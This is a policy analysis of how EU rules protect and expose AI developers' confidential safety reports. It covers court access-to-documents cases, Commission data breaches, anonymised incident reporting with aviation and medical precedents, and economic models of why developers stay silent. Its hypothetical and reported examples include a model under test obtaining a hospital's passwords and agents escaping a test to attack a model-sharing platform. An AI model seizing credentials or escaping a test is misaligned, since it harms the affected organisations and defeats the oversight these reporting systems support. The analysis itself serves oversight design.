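Drug companies tested these rules in two cases that the Court of Justice decided on 22 January 2020. In the first, PTC Therapeutics had obtained approval for Translarna, a treatment for a life-threatening disease. According to the General Court of the European Union, another drug company asked the European Medicines Agency for PTC's clinical study report a year later. The second case concerned toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine made by MSD Animal Health. The agency decided to release the reports in both cases with some redactions. The IPKat's *The right of public to access documents* (2020) notes that the agency treated only a very small portion as confidential.

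The Court rejected the companies' argument that the agency should have presumed the entire reports to be confidential. According to *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020), an institution may presume certain kinds of document to be confidential, but it is always free to examine each document individually.

A company that opposes disclosure must therefore show how releasing particular passages would "specifically and actually" harm its commercial interests. It has to explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable. PTC had not identified the sensitive passages or explained the risk to the agency before the agency made its decision. MSD had not done so in the General Court, which heard the case first. Witness statements submitted after the agency's decisions came too late, because the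 Court judges a decision on the information available when the agency made it.

The companies also argued that a report combining published and unpublished data would give competitors a "roadmap" to a similar product, but this argument failed too, according to Allen & Overy's *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*. In *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*, the think tank cep criticised the PTC judgment for not dealing adequately with the possibility that others might misuse the data, a problem the court had acknowledged.

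### Would an AI developer fare better?

The main lesson applies here too, because the same regulation covers the Commission. A developer cannot assume that labeling a whole Model Report "confidential" will protect all of it. When it submits the report, it should mark the sensitive passages and explain what a rival could do with each one. This is compatible with the Code because the Office still receives the full text.

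However, the drug agency had finished its approval procedure before the requests arrived, so it could hardly have argued that disclosure would undermine an investigation. The AI Office could make that argument, because it does not approve models and its supervision continues for as long as a model is on the market.

That argument is strongest after the Commission has opened formal proceedings. In competition and state aid cases, the Court has let the Commission presume that its whole investigation file is confidential, partly because special rules already limit who may read the file. The 2026 procedural rules impose similar limits, so the Commission could probably rely on the same presumption. Its position is weaker before proceedings begin. The European Ombudsman, citing EU case law, says the European Central Bank cannot rely on a general presumption to refuse access to documents about its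 supervisory work. If the same applies to the AI Office, the Office would have to justify any refusal by what the report contains.

Article 78 makes it easier to refuse access but probably does not justify refusal on its own, because the Court usually tries to apply access rules and confidentiality rules together. In *Baumeister* (2018), a case about a German financial regulator, the Court held that not everything in a supervisor's file is confidential. It added that business secrets normally lose their protection after five years unless the company shows that they still matter commercially, though an AI architecture may lose its value sooner.

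The table gives the likely result if someone requested the developer's Model Report before any formal proceedings.

| Passage | Main ground for refusal | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the new architecture | Commercial interests | Withheld, if the developer explains how a rival could use it |
| Sample answers about pathogens | Public security | Withheld, and no public interest can override the refusal |
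| Score in the pathogen test | Commercial interests, perhaps public security | Uncertain; bad publicity alone is a weak reason to refuse |
| Reasons for accepting the risk | Commercial interests | Mostly released, unless they reveal secret methods or weak points in the safeguards |

An applicant could still argue that an overriding public interest justifies releasing the score, but this is hard to prove. The Court generally expects reasons specific to the case, and a general appeal to transparency is not enough. Wyatt (2019) critically examines the Court's interpretation in *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure*. For an AI model, the best reason would be that the report reveals a grave danger nobody is addressing, but an applicant who has not read the report can hardly know that. EU environmental law avoids this problem by presuming an overriding public interest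 in disclosing information about emissions, but the AI Act has no similar presumption for dangerous test results.

### Hackers and leaks

Developers also have to consider people who obtain documents unlawfully. The closest precedent involves the European Medicines Agency, the same agency as in the medicine cases. In December 2020, it disclosed a cyberattack in which intruders had accessed documents about the Covid-19 vaccine developed by Pfizer and BioNTech. Some of the stolen material appeared online the following month, and the agency said part of it had been altered before publication. Companies had been legally required to give the agency their data, and the agency had a duty to keep it confidential.

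The Commission has had its own breaches. An attack on 24 March 2026 hit part of its cloud infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026). CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports that the attacker used a compromised access key to take data from websites hosted for up to 71 clients, including at least 29 EU bodies outside the Commission. Four days later, an extortion group published about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. In February, the Commission had disclosed another breach, which affected employee data, according to Engadget's *European Commission confirms data breach*.

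This record should worry developers, but it does not show that Model Reports are easy to steal. The March attack affected a website-hosting service, and the Commission said its internal systems were untouched. The Office could store a Model Report on a separate system with few users, and Article 78 requires adequate security wherever the report is kept.

Access to the model itself is a greater risk. The procedural rules let the Commission demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it. A stolen report might save a competitor some research, but a thief with the weights could run the model and remove its safeguards. In May 2026, when the Commission was discussing voluntary access to OpenAI's model, its spokesman named the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's digital department as possible recipients, according to The Decoder. If all three held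 copies, attackers would have more places to target. The rules do not require the Commission to take a copy, so its experts could work on the developer's own systems.

The Commission can order the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the Commission's evaluators are doing, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could learn which tests to prepare for. But without those logs, it would be harder to notice an intruder using the evaluators' accounts, or to prove afterwards how a theft happened. An independent party could keep the logs and release them only if a breach was suspected.

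If information leaks, the developer can seek damages from the EU under Article 340 of the Treaty. The best-known precedent is the case of Stanley Adams, who gave the Commission evidence against his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, in the 1970s. The Commission handed over documents that helped the company to identify him, and a Swiss court convicted him of economic espionage. In 1985, the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of his losses, because it found that Adams had also been careless.

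A developer would find it harder to win damages from the Commission after a hack than after a careless disclosure by an official, because a successful attack does not by itself prove that the Commission's security was inadequate. The developer would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the Commission's duties, the amount of its own loss and a direct link between them. It could also sue a competitor that used the stolen architecture and knew, or should have known, where it came from. Neither claim would help much if the thief had published the weights, since a court cannot recover every copy.

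## What is gained and lost when a disclosure is anonymised?

A developer that fears leaks may want to anonymise what it discloses, which means removing the names and details that identify the source or subject. The AI Office can still question the developer and check the repair if it receives a full report and removes the names itself before warning other companies, but not if the developer hides its name from the Office. Rivals may guess the name in both cases, because so few companies build these models.

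### Four practices with one name

Take the earlier near miss, in which an engineer ended a test after the model had obtained a hospital's passwords. People might use the word "anonymous" for any of these ways of disclosing it:

- The engineer tells the AI Office what happened and at which company, but not who she is.
- The developer sends the Office an account of the failure through a law firm that will not name its client.
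- The developer reports under its own name, and the Office then warns other developers without revealing whose model it was.
- The Office publishes only a total, such as four cases of stolen passwords in a year.

| What stays hidden | What the AI Office knows | Can this satisfy a developer's EU reporting duties? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's name | The developer, the model and the failure | Not if only the engineer reports, because the duty is the developer's; the developer's own report can omit employees' names |
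| The developer's name | Only the failure | No |
| The developer's name, but only from other companies and the public | Everything in the report | Yes |
| Everything except totals | Everything, if the Office does the counting; only a number, if the developer does | Only if the Office counts from full reports |

An incident report under the Code must name the model involved, which identifies the developer. The Office also cannot tell whether a provider has met its duty under Article 55 of the Act without knowing which provider sent the report. A company outside the Code, such as Meta, might argue that the Article requires information about the incident and not about the sender, but this argument is weak for that reason. Mandatory reporting systems in other industries also usually identify the sender. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026)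 reviewed nine American industries and found that most mandatory systems are either open or confidential. In a confidential system, the recipient knows who sent the report but may not reveal it.

The law allows more anonymity for near misses. No EU rule requires a separate report about the hospital passwords, so the developer could lawfully describe the test to the Office anonymously. However, a signatory would have to put its name to any resulting update of its Model Report.

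### What the AI Office can no longer do

Suppose the law firm writes that the model found the passwords in "an internal tool". The Office would want to know whether the tool was connected to the real hospital, which safeguards were active and whether customers already use the same model. It could not formally request this information under Article 91, because it would not know which provider to ask. If the letter added that the developer had since repaired the fault, officials could not test the model to check. They also could not fine a developer that had ignored the fault, or notice that the same company had had three similar failures.

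The Office could recover some of what is lost through anonymity. Its whistleblower tool already lets anonymous people answer questions through a secure inbox, and a law firm could similarly pass on questions to its client. A permanent code number for each source would show which reports came from the same company. But officials would still need the developer's name to examine the model or order a repair.

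Hiding the engineer's name removes much less information. The Office would still know which developer to question and which model to test, but it would have more trouble judging how much the engineer had seen. A very specific question to the company might also reveal that someone on a small team had talked.

### Five incidents, or one reported five times

When reports don't name companies, a regulator may be unable to tell whether they describe the same incident. Suppose the AI Office receives five such reports in March, each describing an AI agent that used a stolen password to enter a firm's cloud storage. All five could concern one attack, reported by the developer, the customer that built the agent, the cloud company, the victim and an outside security firm, in which case one company has a fault to repair. They could also come from five developers whose models failed in the same way.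 The whole industry may then have a common weakness, and the Office should warn everyone.

If the Office mistakes one attack for five, it raises a false alarm and may neglect something more serious, while mistaking five attacks for one may leave the repair to a single developer. Dates and technical details help the Office tell attacks apart, but senders often remove these to avoid identification.

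The solution is to match the reports before removing the names. Staff at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which covers American aviation, combine several reports of the same event into one database record, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. The original reports still carry names when this happens.

Duplicate reports are also useful because a second account of the same event can fill gaps in the first. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the regulator's database and added information to another 7% that had also come from other sources.

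The overlap between two groups of reports can help to estimate how many incidents nobody reported. Suppose developers report 20 incidents, their customers report 15, and 10 appear in both groups. The customers reported half of the developers' 20 incidents, so their 15 may be about half of the true total, which would then be about 30. The two groups reported 25 separate incidents, which leaves about five that neither reported. This calculation assumes that customers are no more likely to report an incident that the developer also reported. In practice, serious incidents are more likely to appear in both groups, so the true total is probably higher. The method fails if the reports lack names or other details that show which incidents appear in both groups.

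### Finding one developer among eight

Removing a company's name from a disclosure may not hide its identity. Adding Meta to the seven companies named earlier that have accepted the Code's safety chapter gives eight. Suppose the AI Office warns all eight that "a model under test obtained working passwords for a hospital". An outsider who considers them equally likely to be the source would give each a 12.5% chance.

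The Office then adds that the test took place in June and that the model could carry out a complex cyberattack without human help. If only two companies had such a model in June, each has a 50% chance of being the source. Finally, the Office explains that the model stored the passwords in a notebook shared between users on the same team. If only one of the two companies offers that feature, the reader knows the source.

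Rivals can identify the source sooner than the public can, because each rival knows it did not send the report and so starts with seven candidates instead of eight. If a rival is one of the two companies that remain after the second clue, it knows the other is the source. Removing the name therefore gives the developer the least protection from rivals, probably the readers it most wants to hide its identity from.

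Later news can also reveal which developer an anonymised disclosure is about. A warning that agents had escaped from a test and attacked a platform for sharing AI models might have seemed vague at first, but it would have pointed to OpenAI as soon as the July attack on Hugging Face became public.

The obvious response is to remove the revealing details, but other developers may need them:

| Content of the warning | Possible sources, for an outsider | What another developer could do |
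|---|---|---|
| A model under test obtained a hospital's passwords | Eight | Very little, beyond a general review |
| The same, with the month and the model's level of capability | Two | Check its own models of similar capability |
| The same, with the shared notebook | One | Test for the same failure and repair it |

The month helps to identify the source but hardly helps anyone repair a model, so the Office could drop it or give only the year. The shared notebook explains how the failure happened. The Office could describe it more generally, for instance by advising developers to check whether their models save passwords anywhere that another user's session can read. That advice would apply to several products, and developers could still use it to test for the problem.

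General wording works less well if the failure depends on an unusual design. If only one company uses that design, the others may not need the warning yet. The decision is harder when one company has released a feature and others are about to copy it. A precise warning would help them most before they release it, but at that point it would also identify the first company.

Anonymising a report also doesn't make it safe to share, because a working jailbreak is just as useful to an attacker without the developer's name on it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considered whether the British and American AI safety institutes should give other countries' institutes reports of cyber incidents at leading developers. She concluded that detailed reports could expose the companies' weaknesses and make their models easier to steal, though less detailed ones might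 be suitable. The Office would therefore have to check each warning for details that help an attacker as well as details that identify the developer.

### What pilots tell NASA

Aviation provides the best-known evidence that anonymity can encourage disclosure. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

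The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to collect such reports. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive them itself. NASA became the intermediary because it had expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots. The system began operating in April 1976.

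NASA at first knows who sent each report, because the form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts screen the report within five working days and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip with a time stamp, remove anything else that could identify the reporter, and destroy the original. The reporter keeps the strip as proof of filing, but NASA no longer has a record of the name.

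The regulator accepts limits on its own powers. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises not to seek the reports from NASA or use them in enforcement. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension on four conditions:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified.
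- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with names attached, and its reporting system does not replace any report that other rules require. The system therefore mainly covers errors and near misses, which the regulator might otherwise not hear about.

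The system received about 400 reports a month at first. NASA says it now usually receives more than 10,000, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. By April 2026, the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In 2023, Los Angeles airport responded to an alert about confusing markings by saying it would enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway. Another alert led the FAA to arrange for a navigation chart to be corrected.

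These figures show that people use the system and that some reports lead to repairs, but not how many crashes it has prevented, a number NASA calls "unknowable". Easier online filing may explain part of the growth in reports. The FAA adopted confidentiality, protection from penalties and an independent recipient together, so the totals don't isolate the effect of removing names.

### Why the aviation model fits engineers better than companies

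The Los Angeles alert named the airport but not the pilot. Aviation alerts can usually omit the reporter's name because the person who reports a fault is separate from the thing that needs repair. When a developer reports a fault in its own model, naming the model identifies the developer. An engineer who reports the fault is in a position closer to the pilot's, since the AI Office can name the model to the developer without naming the engineer.

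Pilots are also harder to identify because so many of them file reports. Airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026 alone, so a reader who knew the month and the reporter's profession would still have thousands of reports to choose from. The equivalent clues in the hospital example left only two developers. An AI engineer is harder to identify than a developer but easier than a pilot, because perhaps only a dozen people saw a particular test.

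Wei and Heim give other reasons to doubt that the aviation model would transfer to AI. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Labour unions, which help run one of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, hardly exist in AI. Harm from a general-purpose AI model can appear in a hospital, a bank or a school, so the people who know about it may not think of themselves as part of one industry.

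Staffing could be another problem. NASA employs retired controllers and mechanics, as well as active and retired pilots, and does not let its analysts hold continuing jobs with airlines or the FAA. A body for AI would need people who understand the most advanced models but do not work for the companies that build them.

An American version of the system for railways, also run by NASA with similar promises of confidentiality, shows that the design alone is not enough to secure participation. According to 2022 figures that Wei and Heim cite, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some withdrew because they considered it ineffective. One railway company could stay out without leaving a large gap, but if two of eight AI developers did, the system would lose a quarter of its possible sources.

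### Evidence from medicine

Near misses make up most of the reports in some medical reporting systems. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A system that accepted only reports of serious harm would have missed nearly all of these incidents. The proportions may differ for AI, but the study supports collecting reports of near misses.

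Fear of lawsuits may discourage doctors from reporting incidents as much as fear of being named does. In a survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of court cases, though the survey measured only what they expected to do. The result suggests that removing a name from the published version would not reassure someone if a court could still demand the original report.

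Medical device manufacturers report under different rules. MedWatch, the reporting programme of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), accepts reports from doctors and patients, but manufacturers must report certain failures. According to one analysis cited by Wei and Heim, about 90% of the reports in the FDA's database came from manufacturers acting under that obligation. The FDA removes patients' details and trade secrets before it publishes reports about devices, but it normally keeps the names of the manufacturer and the device. Hospitals need those names to know which device to stop using.

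The FDA's experience also shows that the public can miss safety problems when it receives less detail. For about two decades, the agency let some manufacturers file periodic summaries of certain device failures instead of individual public reports. In 2019, Kaiser Health News reported that the public database contained 84 injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while the non-public summaries covered nearly 10,000 malfunctions. The FDA knew about these failures, but a surgeon searching the public database would have seen only a tiny fraction of them. The agency ended the practice in 2019 and released the old data.

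### Evidence from cybersecurity

A disclosure loses little by being anonymised when recipients can use the information without knowing its source. The American government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, launched in 2016, collected technical signs of cyberattacks, such as internet addresses that attackers were using, and passed them on without naming the company that had supplied them unless it agreed. A recipient can block a malicious address without knowing who reported it. Some warnings about AI misuse, such as a list of accounts that one group of attackers controls, are also useful without the source's name. But a failure inside a model is hard to interpret without knowing about the model's training, tools and safeguards.

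Anonymity didn't guarantee a steady supply of indicators. In 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of indicators the programme shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor had stopped sharing them. Any AI information-sharing scheme with only a few members faces the same danger.

The clearest measured benefit in the studies that Wei and Heim review comes from a system in which companies must identify themselves. Kesari (2023) found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average when American states required companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Wei and Heim suggest that the requirement may have deterred unsafe practices. Anonymous reports could hardly have done that, because officials cannot penalise a company they cannot identify.

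Kesari also found that states that closed a loophole in their definition of a breach had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. The loophole exempted stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. The AI Office would have similar trouble detecting such omissions if it did not know which companies had reported.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

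Leading AI developers already exchange some information about risks in confidence. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to do so. The six companies that share information under it are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information:

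- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks.
- Threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement under which recipients may use shared information only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. The agreement thus protects companies by restricting both who receives the information and how they may use it. A member could use a jailbreak disclosed by a rival to fix its own model, but not to criticise the rival's security in an advertisement.

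The Forum's published descriptions do not specify whether recipients learn which company supplied a warning. With six members, hiding the name would achieve little, because a recipient can rule itself out and has a 20% chance of guessing the source before reading any details. Restrictions on how recipients use the information are therefore probably more valuable here than anonymity.

After the first year, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged jailbreak collections and safety protocols, among other things, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. This is plausible, but it is the industry's own assessment. The update does not state how many warnings members sent, how quickly others acted or whether any member contributed much less than the rest, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share information often or only occasionally.

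The agreement does not help a developer meet its EU duties, because the AI Office is not a party to it. The Forum said in May 2026 that it was still exploring how to share information with governments. It also planned to include other AI companies; xAI and Mistral AI are not among the six.

The Forum argues that near misses and early warning signs usually belong in voluntary exchanges, not mandatory incident reports. It warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. That concern applies to the Code. If Anthropic told Google about a near miss, Google might have to reassess its own risks and update its Model Report, because the Code covers near misses involving similar models. Google would then have to explain the update to the AI Office without breaking its promise of confidentiality to Anthropic.

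The permitted uses include "compliance procedures directly related to AI safety and security", which might cover Google's reassessment. It is less clear that they would let Google repeat Anthropic's information in a report to a regulator. Google could test its own model for the same weakness and report the result, as a developer might do with a customer's logs. The Office would then learn about the weakness in Google's model but not the near miss at Anthropic.

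### California's annual totals

California combines confidential reports with anonymised publication. Under the state's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public can also report them, through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law exempts these reports from California's public records law, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, an online legal library. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed.

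The emergency office can see who sent each report, so the state can know which developer had an incident while readers of the annual report do not. The office can also combine a developer's report with a customer's report of the same event before counting them. Matching will be harder when a report comes from a member of the public who doesn't know which company's model was involved.

Totals hide individual companies well when they cover hundreds of them, but they may protect AI developers less than the law's wording implies, because a total may cover only one incident. Suppose the first report lists three incidents, one of which was the theft of a model's weights. If a company has already announced such a theft, readers will know which company it was. If two companies have announced two of the incidents, readers can narrow the search for the third to the remaining developers.

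Other developers would also learn little from seeing the theft counted in a total. They would need to know how the thieves got in, but the law excludes details that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The totals are more useful to lawmakers, who could see from them which kinds of incident occur and whether the number is growing. But a rise from two incidents to four could easily be due to chance or better detection.

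The report cannot serve as a warning because it comes out only once a year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports due to the Legislature, lists the due date as 1 January each year. An incident that the emergency office reviews in the first week of January 2027 might not appear until 2028. By then, the details would be less commercially sensitive, but other developers could have released several models with the same fault.

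## When does a developer profit from saying little?

Confidentiality and anonymity make reporting a danger less damaging to a developer, but the developer may still earn more by keeping quiet. Economists have studied this choice since the late 1970s, mostly in markets where sellers know more than their customers about a product's quality. Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, every seller except the worst reveals what it knows, even if no law requires it. Few of those conditions hold for AI developers, so a purely self-interested company would often stay silent about a danger that nobody else is likely to discover.

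### Why silence should look like bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the result in 1981. Dranove and Jin review later research in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) and call the process "unraveling". The best company discloses to stand out from the rest, the second best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on.

Suppose customers would pay four developers €130 million, €80 million, €50 million and €40 million a year if they knew how safe each model was. Since they can't tell the models apart, they offer every silent developer the average, €75 million. The two developers with the safest models can get more by publishing their test results, so they do. Customers then know that a silent developer has one of the two less safe models and offer only €45 million, so the developer that could get €50 million publishes too. Customers can then infer that the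 only silent developer has the least safe model, which is what they would have learned from its report.

Disclosure laws would be unnecessary if markets always worked this way, but Dranove and Jin note that restaurants have not usually shown customers their hygiene reports until regulation compelled them. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in food labeling, where makers of healthy products publish nutritional information under voluntary rules and makers of unhealthy ones often don't.

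Dranove and Jin list eight conditions for unraveling. Most of them fail for AI developers.

| Condition | Does it hold for AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Quality has a single, well-defined dimension | No; a model can refuse to help with pathogens and still be dangerous in cyberattacks |
| Sellers know their product's quality and buyers don't | Partly; developers know the most, but their tests can miss dangers |
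| Disclosure costs nothing | No; it can help rivals or delay a launch |
| Competing sellers don't react strategically to each other | No; a few large developers compete closely |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement in quality | Doubtful; many of the potential victims are not customers |
| Buyers all want the same thing | No; a bank and a games studio worry about different failures |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful; many don't know which tests a developer could have published |
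| Everyone knows how much quality varies across the market | No; nobody knows how common dangerous capabilities are |

The fifth condition matters most for systemic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A customer who uses a model to write software may not pay extra for a version that is worse at designing pathogens.

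The AI Office also can't respond to a developer's silence as a customer could, by paying less or buying elsewhere. Suspicious officials can send a formal request or order an evaluation, but they can't fine a company merely for being quiet. Because Model Reports are confidential, customers don't see which developers were candid with the Office, so candour doesn't increase a developer's sales.

Sometimes a whole industry has a reason to withhold information. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette manufacturers. They were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the news could reduce demand for every brand. The developer of the safest model might likewise prefer that the public not learn how easily models in general can help an amateur make a weapon.

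### Rivals, and audiences that can't tell hiding from ignorance

In 1983, the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia examined what happens when disclosure has a fixed cost, for instance because rivals can use the information. As *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises his result, companies then disclose only news good enough to justify the cost, and a higher cost raises that threshold.

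Suppose publishing a report costs each of the four developers €15 million because rivals can copy from it. The two best developers still publish, since they keep €115 million and €65 million. The developer worth €50 million would keep only €35 million if it published, so it stays silent and is valued at €45 million, the average of its worth and the worst developer's. If the cost rises to €40 million, the second-best developer also stays silent.

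A developer may profit from saying little about a new architecture in a Model Report if rivals might see the summary and copy the design. The risk of copying explains less about why a developer would withhold a bad test score, which a rival can hardly copy. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would not change their company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the managers have anything to disclose.

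If publication is again free but there is an even chance that any given developer never ran the tests, a silent developer may have poor results or none. Developers without results are worth €75 million on average. Developers hiding poor results are worth €45 million on average, and there are half as many of them. Customers therefore offer a silent developer the weighted average, €65 million. The two weakest developers now gain from hiding their results, even though publishing is free.

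The AI Office has trouble interpreting a company's silence about near misses and unusual dangers. If it hears nothing about models stealing passwords during tests, it can't tell whether this never happened, whether nobody noticed or whether the company decided not to mention it. By contrast, a signatory of the Code can hardly claim that it never tested its model for help with biological weapons, because the Code requires it to assess that risk.

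*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two theories in one model, where the company knows what disclosure would cost it but the audience doesn't. Verrecchia's theory is the case where the cost is the same for every company. In Dye's, the cost is zero for a company that has information and infinite for one that doesn't, since it has nothing to disclose. The general model fits the AI Office's situation fairly well, because officials can't easily check how much a trade secret is worth.

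Bertomeu and colleagues find that costs do not always prevent full disclosure. If very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so alarming that companies will accept a moderate cost to avoid suspicion. Systemic risk involves extreme outcomes, so developers might disclose more if the Office treated an unexplained gap in a report as a possible sign of catastrophe and acted on it. However, they also show that full disclosure and strategic silence can both be stable in the same circumstances. If developers expect the Office to overlook gaps, they have little reason to fill them.

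### A rule for a self-interested company

A company that cares only about its own profit will report a danger if reporting costs less than the loss it expects from staying silent. That is, it reports if C < p × L, where C is the cost of reporting, p is the chance that someone discovers its silence, and L is the loss it would then suffer.

The developer from the earlier example has an annual turnover of €20 billion and faces a maximum fine of €600 million. Suppose a report would delay a launch at a cost of €100 million. If the fine is the only loss from discovery, the company breaks even when the chance of discovery is 100 divided by 600, or about 17%, and profits from silence when the chance is lower. If discovery would also cost the company €400 million in cancelled contracts, the total loss is €1 billion and the threshold falls to 10%.

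The answer changes considerably with other assumptions:

| What the developer expects | Cost of reporting | Loss if discovered | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €100 million | €600 million | 17% |
| Maximum fine and €400 million in lost contracts | €100 million | €1 billion | 10% |
| The same, but only an even chance that the report delays the launch | €50 million | €1 billion | 5% |
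| No fine, because silence breaks only the Code, but €400 million in lost contracts | €100 million | €400 million | 25% |
| A fine of a tenth of the maximum, and no other loss | €100 million | €60 million | Never pays |

The last row matters because regulators don't always impose the maximum fine. Even the maximum may be too low, since 3% of annual turnover is what a company takes in about 11 days. If reporting would cost the company more than that, a fine alone could not make reporting the cheaper choice, even if the company were certain to be caught.

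The chance of discovery depends largely on how many people know. Suppose a dozen employees saw a bad test result, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling the Office. The chance that at least one does is about 11%. At that level, the company still profits from silence if it fears only the maximum fine, but not if it would also lose €400 million in contracts. The chance is 26% with 30 employees and 5% with five. A company could therefore make silence profitable by restricting access to its safety results. But employees influence each other, so one resignation might prompt several reports, or a loyal team might make none.

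### What the rule leaves out

The company counts harm to other people only if they can sue it or take their business elsewhere. Suppose an early report would let officials or other developers respond in time, reducing the chance of a €50 billion disaster by 0.4 percentage points. The report would be worth €200 million to society, twice what the delay costs the company. A company that counted this harm as its own would report even if nobody could find out that it had stayed silent.

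The rule also treats the company as a single decision-maker. A manager whose bonus depends on launching in June may lose more from a delay than from a fine imposed three years later, perhaps after the manager has left. A safety researcher who would have to live with the consequences may consider the fine worse than the delay. How much the company discloses depends on which of them decides what goes into the report.

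A third choice is to fix the weakness and say nothing. With ordinary software, a company can often fix a weakness before announcing it. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) explains that fixing a weakness in an AI model may require expensive retraining, make the model worse at other tasks or be impossible. Developers may therefore leave models with known weaknesses online. A report about such a weakness describes a danger that still exists, so it is more likely to lead to restrictions than a report about a weakness that has been fixed.

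Reporting a risk can cost a developer more in lawsuits, because victims may use the report as evidence. Experts at a workshop summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that developers need some protection from liability if they are to disclose risks early. But a developer that expects victims to sue anyway may do better in court if it can show that it warned the authorities promptly.

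### Saying less without staying silent

A developer can reveal less without hiding results it already has. The least visible way is to gather less information. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work showing that mandatory disclosure can discourage companies from gathering information. For example, a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

Suppose a thorough safety test costs €5 million and saves a developer €20 million on average by finding faults early. If the developer can keep the result private, it will run the test. Now suppose the test has a 30% chance of producing a result that the developer must report, which would lead to the €100 million delay. The expected cost of the test rises to €35 million, which is more than the test saves, so a self-interested developer would not run it.

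The AI Act limits this tactic by requiring providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them. But a company that can't skip a test may still choose easy questions, stop early or avoid the scenarios most likely to go wrong. It may also concentrate on the dangers it has to report, such as the Code's four named risks, and neglect others. Dranove and Jin suggest a similar effect in medicine, where published ratings may have encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients.

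Paying outsiders to run the tests may not solve the problem. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, model a profit-seeking certifier and find that it would design its service so that some sellers never learn the quality of their own product. The public receives only part of the information as a result. A regulator seeking maximum transparency would prefer a less precise test that more sellers agreed to take. This result applies more to commercial testing firms than to non-profits such as METR.

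A developer can also say less by interpreting reporting thresholds narrowly. Musser and colleagues found "deep uncertainty" about what counts as a weakness in an AI system. For example, someone who wears sunglasses in front of a facial recognition camera may be attacking the system or just shielding their eyes from the sun. The Code's standard for updating a Model Report after a near miss leaves similar room for judgement. If five tests go slightly wrong, a company could decide that none "materially undermined" its safety case, even if together they reveal a serious pattern.

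A company can also disclose everything in a form that few people will understand. *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, a theoretical paper on financial reporting, models a manager who must announce news but can choose how informative and complicated the announcement is. In the model, only expert investors understand complicated announcements, and managers with extreme news are more likely to choose complexity. If a developer puts a bad test score on page 214 of a 300-page Model Report, an official who reads from the start at three minutes per page will take nearly 11 hours to reach it.

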